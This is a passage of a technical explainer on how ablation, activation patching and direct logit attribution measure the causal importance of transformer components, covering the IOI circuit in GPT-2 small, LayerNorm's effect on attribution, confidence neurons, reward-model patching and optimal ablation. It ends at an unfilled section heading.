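# How faithfully ablation, scaling and activation patching measure the causal importance of attention heads and MLPs

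## What it means to measure a component's causal importance

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Much of the work on language models relies on one kind of experiment. Researchers choose a behaviour of the model, change the output of one internal part while the model runs, and measure how much the behaviour changes. They use the size of that change as the part's importance score.

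Such experiments are unusually easy to run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) points out that causal analysis of a neural network has almost the opposite difficulties from most other causal analysis, because the researcher knows every parameter, can read every variable and can intervene at will, but the variables have no obvious meaning. It is harder to say which causal quantity the resulting number measures, and whether that quantity is what people mean when they call a component important.

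### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its description of the transformer on this running sum, called the residual stream. The residual stream carries results from each layer to later layers and does no processing itself.

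A component is one attention head or one MLP layer. Both kinds add their output to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of what it reads there and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel (twelve in GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019), and their outputs are added together. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

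After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that each logit is a sum, with one term for every component and one for the original token. This follows because the final vector is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is a linear map. It holds exactly only if we ignore LayerNorm, a rescaling step before the unembedding.

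### The common recipe

Before researchers intervened on attention heads, they mostly inspected plots of their attention weights. These plots are easy to make, and many made linguistic sense. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this practice lost credibility around 2019, when experiments showed that changing an attention pattern drastically could leave the prediction unchanged, and that deleting highly attended tokens often had little effect. In the same year, Michel and colleagues set the output of each of the 144 heads in BERT, a language model from Google, to zero in turn and found that most contributed little to performance.

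The recipe has changed only in its details since. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The behaviour is that the model continues with "Mary". For a metric, take the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Run the model once and record the metric. Then run it again, but when the chosen component produces its output h, substitute another vector h′ and let everything after that point recompute. The score is

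importance = metric (normal run) − metric (run with h′ in place of h)

Researchers can replace a component's output with a vector of zeros, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. Doing this for every component lets them rank the components by how much each replacement changes the model's output.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than any other metric. It cancels out the effects of components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that make the model expect a name at all. It also moves roughly in proportion to what components add to the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the difference can grow because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost, so an intervention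 that damages a confidently wrong model can look like an improvement. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately as well.

### Indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), the task that supplies much of the evidence on these methods. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt names two people, then repeats one name as the subject of a second clause. The right continuation is the other name, the indirect object. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

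A circuit is a set of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. The IOI circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Together, they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and sorted the heads into seven roles. A label such as 9.6 gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

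| Role | Heads | What they do on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
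| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | At the final position, pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | At the final position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 (10.7, 11.10) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the name movers' job when researchers remove the name movers |

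Wang and colleagues did not base the labels on the removal experiments alone. To check that name movers copy names, they passed the vector for a name through each head's output matrices. For name movers, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers did not trace the MLPs, so the published circuit describes only the attention heads and leaves the MLPs intact. Removing any single MLP other than the first left performance good, but removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task.

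IOI is popular partly because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing it: the answer is a single token and so easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a literature to compare results with. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a more important reason. Importance scores have to be checked against an independent answer, and the paper describes the IOI circuit as the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. Researchers worked out the circuit by hand, removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones, and gave each head a function.

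That is a fair case, but the manual analysis relied on ablation and patching, so the circuit is not fully independent of the methods that researchers now check against it. The circuit also covers only one small, old model and one family of sentences. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the logits did not attend to the two names.

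### Direct and total effect

The importance of the duplicate-token heads depends on which effect we measure. McGrath and colleagues define the two main ones. The total effect of changing a component's output is the change in the metric when everything downstream responds as it normally would. The direct effect is the change in the metric when the experimenter holds every other component at its value from the normal run, so that only the component's own addition to the final sum differs. Ablation measures the total effect. Passing the component's output through the unembedding matrix approximates the direct effect, provided the LayerNorm rescaling stays fixed.

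A component can affect the answer directly only through what it adds at the final position, because information from any other position needs an attention head to carry it there. The duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", four words before the end, so their output there has zero direct effect. It influences the answer only through the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so ranking heads by direct effect would miss the duplicate-token heads.

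A head's direct effect can also be larger than the effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but whose removal lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later computation makes up the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. Both figures are correct, since the first measures the head's direct contribution and the second measures the net effect of removing it.

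### Necessity, sufficiency and averages

Calling a component "responsible" for a behaviour can also mean that it is necessary or that it is sufficient, and these claims need separate tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The usual test of sufficiency is weaker than this definition. It runs the model on a prompt that does not elicit the behaviour, inserts the component's output from a prompt that does, and checks whether the behaviour appears. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a late component's output also carries the results of everything upstream. For example, restoring a name mover's output also restores the effect of the S-inhibition heads on it, so a component can pass the test without producing the behaviour alone.

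A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and sufficient without being necessary. If a behaviour needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one after both have been removed doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, removing one has no effect, and restoring one after both have been removed recovers the behaviour. Activation patching tests necessity by noising and sufficiency by denoising, so the two methods can give different results for the same component without any error in the experiment.

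In the either-or case, ablating one component at a time misses both parts. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) takes redundancy to be very common in neural networks and infers that ablation probably misses more components than people expect, with no clear way to tell how many or which. Guaranteeing that all of them are found would require testing every combination of components, and for 144 heads the number of combinations has 44 digits.

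*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to how researchers report such results. A patching experiment shows that intervening on a set of components shifts the output on average, but researchers often call that set "the mechanism", which implies that it is necessary and that no other set would do. Strict necessity is a claim about a particular input: without this component, the output on this prompt would have been different. An average over prompts does not establish this. For example, a head that adds 1 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the logit difference on every prompt.

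Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from Pythia-410M, a small openly available model, and recorded the effect on thousands of separate tokens. The effect of removing the same head varied widely from token to token. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the effect of removal had no clear relation to the direct effect.

An average also depends on the prompts used to compute it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher logit 23% of the time. On these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which cannot happen in the original templates.

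### Two meanings of "faithful"

"Faithful" means different things for importance scores and for circuits. A faithful score matches what the component does in the model. Kadem and Zheng contrast this with plausibility, which is only agreement with human intuition. In the test they give, removing high-scoring components should hurt performance in proportion to their scores, and removing low-scoring components should hardly affect it.

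Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and computing how much of the behaviour remains. For the IOI circuit, this changed the logit difference by 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's performance. The result depends on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices, including what replaces the removed outputs and at which token positions.

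A good circuit score does not show that the circuit includes every important component. Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit without the ten backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, even though the negative name movers have some of the strongest direct effects of any heads in the model.

### The assumption that effects add up

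All these distinctions would be harmless in a simple enough model. Suppose the metric were a plain sum,

metric = constant + w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ

where h₁ to hₙ are the component outputs, w is a fixed set of weights, and no component's output depends on any other's. Replacing h₁ with h₁′ would then change the metric by w·(h₁′ − h₁), whatever the other components were doing. Direct and total effect would coincide, because nothing downstream would react. Swapping a component's output for its bad-prompt version in a good run would lose exactly as much as the reverse swap gained in a bad run. Halving a component's output would halve its contribution, and a gradient would predict every intervention exactly. The effect of removing ten components would equal the sum of ten single removals. Zeros, averages and outputs from other prompts would still give different numbers, but only because each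 sets a different h₁′ as the point of comparison.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two swaps agree under a weaker condition. They agree whenever the effect of the component and the effect of everything that bypasses it add together, even if neither effect is linear. For scaling and gradients to agree as well, the effects must also be linear.

The IOI circuit does not meet even the weaker condition. S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so each group's effect depends on the other. Nothing in the model determines how to divide their joint effect between the two groups. Kadem and Zheng say that components of neural networks are often not independent, because heads interact through the residual stream, normalisation ties their outputs together and later components compensate for lost ones. If the effect of removing component A depends on whether component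 B is working, a score for A has to specify the state of B.

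## The residual stream as a sum, and how LayerNorm breaks it

Transformers come close to the simple model in which effects add up, because the final residual stream is a sum. Write e for the vector that the model starts with at the last position, including any fixed biases, and h₁ to hₙ for what the components add there. The final vector is

r = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

An attention layer's output can be written as a sum of separate outputs, one per head. Attention layers are usually described as concatenating the results of all their heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head. Multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same layer output.

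Researchers can check the sum numerically. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared the change in the residual stream across each layer with the attention output plus the MLP output, and reported a median relative error of about one part in ten million. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic. At lower precision it fails even when the sum holds, because each layer's change is a small difference between two large vectors.

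Some models normalise the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, so the terms of the sum are the normalised outputs. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct is one such model, and when *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) added up its raw outputs along one direction, the total was 3.05 times the true value. In Llama and Qwen models, which add the raw outputs, the ratio is about 1. The total can be corrected by multiplying each raw output by the factor that the normalisation applied on that run.

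### The divisor

Before the unembedding matrix reads r, LayerNorm transforms it:

LN(r) = γ ⊙ (r − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries of r and σ is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. The learned vectors γ and β are the same for every input, and ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. RMSNorm leaves out μ and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Most models also apply LayerNorm or RMSNorm before each attention layer and each MLP.

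Subtracting the mean is linear, and γ and β can be folded into the neighbouring weights, so these parts of the formula preserve the sum. Elhage and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their analysis because it merges into those weights "up to a variable scaling". That scaling, the division by σ, breaks the sum because σ depends on the whole of r. Each component therefore affects the number by which the model divides every other component's output.

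### Direct logit attribution

Let u be the vector that reads off the logit difference, which is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", multiplied entry by entry by γ. Suppose also that every vector already has its mean subtracted. Apart from a constant that comes from β,

logit difference = u·r/σ = (u·e + u·h₁ + … + u·hₙ)/σ

Direct logit attribution assigns each component its own term:

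attribution of h = u·h/σ

The value of σ comes from the normal run. One run of the model is enough to score every component, and the scores, together with the term for e, add up to the logit difference.

The direct effect is what happens to the output when h disappears from r and LayerNorm recomputes its divisor. If σ′ is the standard deviation of r − h, then

direct effect of h = u·r/σ − u·(r − h)/σ′

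Subtracting the attribution from this leaves the error:

direct effect − attribution = u·(r − h) × (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The first factor is what the rest of the residual stream adds to the readout. The second is non-zero whenever the divisor changes. Attribution is therefore exact only if removing the component leaves the divisor unchanged or the rest of the stream adds nothing to the readout.

Consider a two-coordinate example in which the normalisation divides a vector by its length, which is RMSNorm up to a constant factor. One component writes (3, 0) and the rest of the model writes (0, 4), so the residual stream is (3, 4). The readout is the second coordinate. The stream has length 5, so the output is 4/5 = 0.8, and attribution gives the component 0/5 = 0. But removing the component leaves (0, 4), which has length 4, and the output rises to 4/4 = 1. The direct effect is therefore 0.8 − 1 =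 −0.2, which matches the error formula's value of 4 × (1/5 − 1/4) = −0.2.

The rest of the stream, (0, 4), has an attribution of 0.8. Removing it leaves (3, 0) and an output of 0, so its direct effect is also 0.8. The two measures agree in this special case because the remaining vector's second coordinate is 0, so the drop in length from 5 to 3 doesn't affect the output. The two attributions add up to the output of 0.8, but the two direct effects add up to only 0.6.

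A real attention head changes the divisor much less than this, but the change rescales everything else in the stream. Suppose a head supplies 1% of the squared length of r, at right angles to the rest. Removing it shrinks σ by about 0.5%. If the other components added 20 to a logit before the removal, they add about 20.1 after it. If the head's attribution was 0.3, its direct effect is therefore only 0.2.

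Later components tend to have more influence on the divisor because the norm of the residual stream grows as it passes through the model. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* puts the average growth in GPT-2 XL at about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. The post's favoured explanation is that LayerNorm makes it hard for a layer to cancel what is already in the stream but easy to outweigh it with something slightly larger.

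### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error LayerNorm causes in GPT-2 small. They then built a version of the model without this error by replacing σ with a fixed number, the average standard deviation over many tokens, which makes LayerNorm linear. An earlier post, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, had done this for GPT-2 small, and the 2025 paper extended it to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

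Replacing every divisor at once damages the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time while they continued to train the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then did those before the attention layers, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra training penalty encouraged the residual stream to have the same spread at every position. GPT-2 small needed 300 training steps and GPT-2 XL needed 800.

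As a control, they trained each original model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table gives the average prediction loss (lower is better) on the Pile, a large public text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
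| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.07 relative to the control, and longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, however, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, because its predictions were extremely overconfident on three of the 10,000 samples. Its median loss stayed close to the original model's.

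For the attribution test, Baroni and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and computed every head's attribution and direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They measured the error as the average absolute gap between the two, divided by the average absolute direct effect. The error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) and 58% in the control. Without LayerNorm it was 0%, which follows from the algebra.

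An error of 49% is large for a method that researchers often treat as a direct reading of the model. However, this is an average over heads, and the error for an individual head can be larger or smaller. It also applies to a single logit on ordinary text. The error grows with whatever the rest of the stream adds to the readout, and a logit difference cancels whatever the other components add equally to both tokens, so the error for a logit difference on a task like IOI could be quite different.

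Researchers could avoid the problem by studying the LayerNorm-free models, but these differ somewhat from the originals. Baroni and colleagues found all of them overconfident and advise caution in using them as stand-ins. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Removing LayerNorm also did not make gradient estimates of patching more accurate.

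### Confidence neurons

Some parts of a model seem to act almost entirely through the divisor, like the component that wrote (3, 0). In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in the last MLP. A neuron here is one output of the MLP's non-linear function, and it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its current value, to the residual stream. A few neurons have very long vectors but almost no direct effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, and Baroni and colleagues call them confidence neurons.

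In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and roughly a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the 50,257 logits. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. This increases the residual stream's norm, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the differences between logits shrink together. The ranking of the tokens hardly changes, but the model gives its top token a lower probability.

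To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with the divisor held at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small. They differed substantially for six confidence neurons, and for some of the six, holding the divisor fixed eliminated most of the effect. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

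The LayerNorm-free models provide a second test. In the original GPT-2 medium, replacing the three strongest confidence neurons with their average activations lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues found no change in entropy or loss, even though those neurons still had long output vectors. The effect was also weaker in the control, so the additional training accounts for some of the weakening.

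These neurons are parts of an MLP, so whole components have the same problem. The direct logit attribution of the last MLP includes the effect of neurons that raise or lower the logits of particular tokens, but omits the MLP's effect on the prediction's confidence.

### Why researchers freeze the divisor

Most researchers nevertheless keep σ at its value from the normal run, which is called freezing LayerNorm. One reason is that with the divisor fixed, any split of an RMSNorm's input into parts gives a matching split of its output (*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, 2026). This holds at every layer, so researchers can trace a logit back through the whole network. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating transformer, builds the frozen divisors into a modified copy of the model and also freezes the attention weights.

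The frozen score is also arguably the better measure of importance. Removing a component usually shrinks the divisor, which enlarges every other contribution and hides part of the removed component's effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) freezes the divisor so that a component's score does not depend on how the rest of the stream rescales. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

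Freezing gives exactly the component's own contribution at the scale of the normal run, but it can add error if the score is supposed to match the result of an actual intervention. *AtP* (2024) concludes from a mathematical analysis that freezing helps to predict the result of a patch when the new residual stream points in a very different direction from the old one but has about the same length. Freezing generally makes the prediction worse when the patch is small compared with the whole stream, as it is for nearly all single components.

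The final divisor is about the same for all heads at a given step, so it does not affect their ranking by frozen score. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats it as a minor problem for this reason. But removing a head changes the divisor by an amount that depends on the head, so ranking heads by direct effect can give a different order. In the two-coordinate example, the component that wrote (3, 0) ties by direct effect with one that wrote nothing.

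Freezing the divisor can also make the measured drop in accuracy either smaller or larger. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) set four coordinates to zero at the inputs of a model's full-attention layers and measured accuracy on four benchmarks, with the divisor either recomputed or frozen. In a 340-million-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 29% to 4% with the recomputed divisor and to 15% with the frozen one. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell further with the frozen divisor on three of the four benchmarks. On one of those three, it fell from 53% to 41% with the recomputed divisor and to 20% with the frozen one. The experiment deleted coordinates rather than whole components.

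### Attribution and patching in reward models

Even an exact measure of direct effect misses components that act only through later ones, such as the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit. For heads in early layers, *Logit-Contribution Scoring* ranks leaving out these indirect effects as more serious than leaving out the rescaling. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, also found late heads in a Gemma model that had a direct logit attribution of zero but changed the output when ablated, because they act through the MLPs that follow.

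*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attribution with patching across all the layers of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. A reward model is a transformer that scores a reply with a single number, which developers use as a training signal for chatbots. Its last step multiplies the residual stream by one fixed vector instead of an unembedding matrix, so attribution divides the score among the components as it divides a logit. Both models have 32 layers, and Nadaf treated each attention layer and each MLP as one component, giving 64 per model.

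The patching experiment used pairs of replies to the same prompt, where human or other raters had marked one reply as better. Nadaf ran the model on the better reply, replaced one component's output with its output on the worse reply, and recorded the change in the score. The table compares two rankings of the 64 components, one by the size of this change and the other by the size of their attribution. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

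| Quality the pair tests | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the highest attributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 units of reward), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.3), the second MLP (11.5) and the first attention layer (6.1). On the correctness pair, attention layers in the middle of the model had the largest patching effects.

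Each number in the table comes from a single pair of replies, so the comparison rests on six measurements. Three of the correlations are statistically significant, which means only that they are unlikely to have arisen by chance among the 64 components of one model on one pair. They do not show what would happen on other pairs. The attribution results cover more pairs, and in both models the last MLP was among the top ten components on at least 192 of 200 pairs for every quality in the table.

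Correlations over all components can also understate agreement. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.39 between its attribution scores and patching for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IOI, and traced this to roughly 900 heads whose effects were so small that their order was mostly noise. Such noise could push Nadaf's correlations towards zero, but it would not explain why the top of one list is near the bottom of the other.

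Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy: other paths compensate for a late MLP, while nothing downstream can replace what the early layers supply. This cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no component comes after it. The two measurements also differ in ways unrelated to compensation. Attribution ignores the final normalisation and uses only the last token, whereas patching copies outputs at every position up to the length of the shorter text. If the worse reply is the shorter one, the patch never reaches the last token, the only position where the last MLP can affect the score. Patching the first MLP replaces early information about nearly the whole reply with information about a different reply, so one would expect a large effect.

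The early layers' low attribution is less puzzling, because most of their effect on the score passes through later components. The comparison therefore gives good reason not to use attribution in place of patching, but it does not isolate the error from LayerNorm.

Attribution is also a poor way to choose which components belong in a circuit, according to *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studied transformers that infer formulas from data. Attribution consistently selected larger circuits than patching did, and there was no principled way to set the cut-off.

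But patching can also misidentify what a head does. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for the heads that resolve conflicts between examples in a prompt. Patching clean outputs into the heads that detect a conflict removes the conflict, so those heads appear to resolve it. The paper used direct logit attribution instead, because it measures what each head contributes while the conflict is still present.

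## Ablation: what is removed and what replaces it

Ablation captures the indirect effects that attribution misses, but researchers cannot just leave a component out. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation must replace that output with some vector. The score measures the effect of this particular replacement, and some of the damage may come from the new vector itself.

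### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Let h(x) be a component's output on prompt x, and let μ be its average output over a set of reference prompts. The output is then μ plus a deviation that is specific to the prompt:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What it may add by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | μ and δ(x) | An output that the component never produces |
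| Mean | μ | δ(x) | A blend of many outputs that resembles none of them |
| Resample | h(x′), where x′ is another prompt drawn at random | δ(x) | δ(x′), which is information about the wrong prompt |
| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least damage | δ(x), and μ if the constant differs from it | A vector that helps with the task |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. The vector carries no information about the prompt, but it works like a fixed bias because training adjusted the later weights with it present. Zeroing the head removes this bias and can reduce performance a lot, while mean ablation leaves it in place and gives the head a score near zero.

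Zero would be a neutral value in a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reject dropout as a general solution because it would mean studying a retrained model instead of the original, and because it encourages components to duplicate each other's work, which makes behaviour harder to localise.

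Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation. But μ depends on the reference prompts. If a head makes a name more likely as the next token, its average output over IOI prompts still does so, because the correct next token in every IOI prompt is a name. An average over ordinary web pages would lose most of that effect. Averages can also reveal information about single prompts. Li and Janson averaged each token position separately, which would have made the average at the last position of the longest IOI prompt equal to the output on that prompt alone. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

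Resampling inserts an output that the component actually produces. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about what a model computes, uses resampling rather than zeros or averages. The drawback is that the inserted output comes from a different prompt. For example, a name mover head's output from a sentence about Alice raises the logit of "Alice". A forum comment, *Would you ever really want mean ablation*, objects that resampling therefore biases the model towards one particular corrupt output.

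*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) replaced a random half of the individual numbers that the heads in Mistral 7B compute. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 51% when each number was replaced with its most common value, to 50% with averages, to 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with values from other text. This text consisted of random characters, random tokens or passages written by a model, so resampling from similar prompts would probably do less damage.

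If effects simply added up, mean ablation and resampling would agree on the logit difference. Let w(x) be the readout vector for prompt x, such as "Mary" minus "John". Then

- zero ablation costs w(x)·h(x)
- mean ablation costs w(x)·δ(x)
- resampling costs w(x)·(δ(x) − δ(x′)), which averages to w(x)·δ(x) over many draws of x′

If the logit difference responded linearly to the component's output, with weights w(x) on input x, mean ablation and resampling would have the same effect on average. Zero ablation would differ from both by w(x)·μ, where μ is the component's mean output. A gap between mean ablation and resampling that persists over many draws is therefore a sign that the response is not linear.

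### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without a given component. They measure the damage from ablating it as the KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's, which is zero when the two are identical. Only damage from deletion, the removal of information that later components need, reflects the component's importance. The replacement can also cause damage through spoofing, by inserting false or inconsistent information.

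Their example is a classifier that receives one of two inputs, x or x′, and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. Without that component's information, the model can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the component instead delivers its output for x′ when the input is x, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

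Optimal ablation sets the component to whichever constant causes the least damage:

a* = the vector a that minimises the average, over prompts x, of loss(model on x with h = a, model on x)

No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson started from μ and improved the estimate by gradient descent. In the IOI experiment on single components, they fitted a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and a single constant shared by all later positions.

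Zero, mean and resample ablation all use replacements that do not depend on the current prompt, so they all delete the same information. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from holding each possible value fixed, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. None of these methods can therefore have a lower expected loss than a*, and any loss above that of a* must come from spoofing.

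Li and Janson applied the methods to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs on IOI. They also tried counterfactual replacement, a form of activation patching that replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different random names. They regard it as the best earlier measure of deletion and used it as the reference for the rankings.

| Replacement | Average loss over components | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
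|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives nine times the loss of optimal ablation, and mean ablation gives three times. The choice of ablation method also changes how the components rank, most of all for zero ablation. Counterfactual and optimal ablation give similar losses for the median component, but the losses differ eightfold on average, so a minority of components with large effects must account for most of that difference.

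These results are also evidence against linearity. If the predictions responded linearly to a component and the loss were a squared distance, resampling would produce twice the loss of mean ablation, because it removes δ(x) and adds an unrelated deviation of the same average size. The medians are close to that ratio. But μ would also be the best constant in that case, as Li and Janson show, and in GPT-2 small the fitted constants produce about two thirds less loss than mean ablation.

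### Can the fitted constant help with the task?

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that minimises loss on a task, "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used" for that task, especially if several paths through the model lead to the same answer. But they argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because such redundancy would waste its capacity.

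This reply is weak for IOI, the task used in the comparison, because the backup name movers are spare mechanisms for that task. A constant could also supply information that all the prompts share. It cannot indicate that the answer is "Mary", but it can help the model predict a name. A low score under optimal ablation therefore shows that the model doesn't need the component's output to vary between these prompts, but the model may still need the component.

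Results on other models have not settled which replacement is best. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based method to find circuits with each kind of replacement, then compared the circuits. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the circuit's distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 with counterfactual replacements, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants (lower is better). But they also used counterfactual replacements to score the circuits, which favours circuits found the same way. They found optimal ablation too slow to run on larger models.

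Counterfactual replacements, unlike constants, need a second prompt that matches the first almost token for token. Changing "Paris is a city in the country of" to "Paris is not a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position, so most of the replacements would come from the wrong word.

### When zeros and averages disagree

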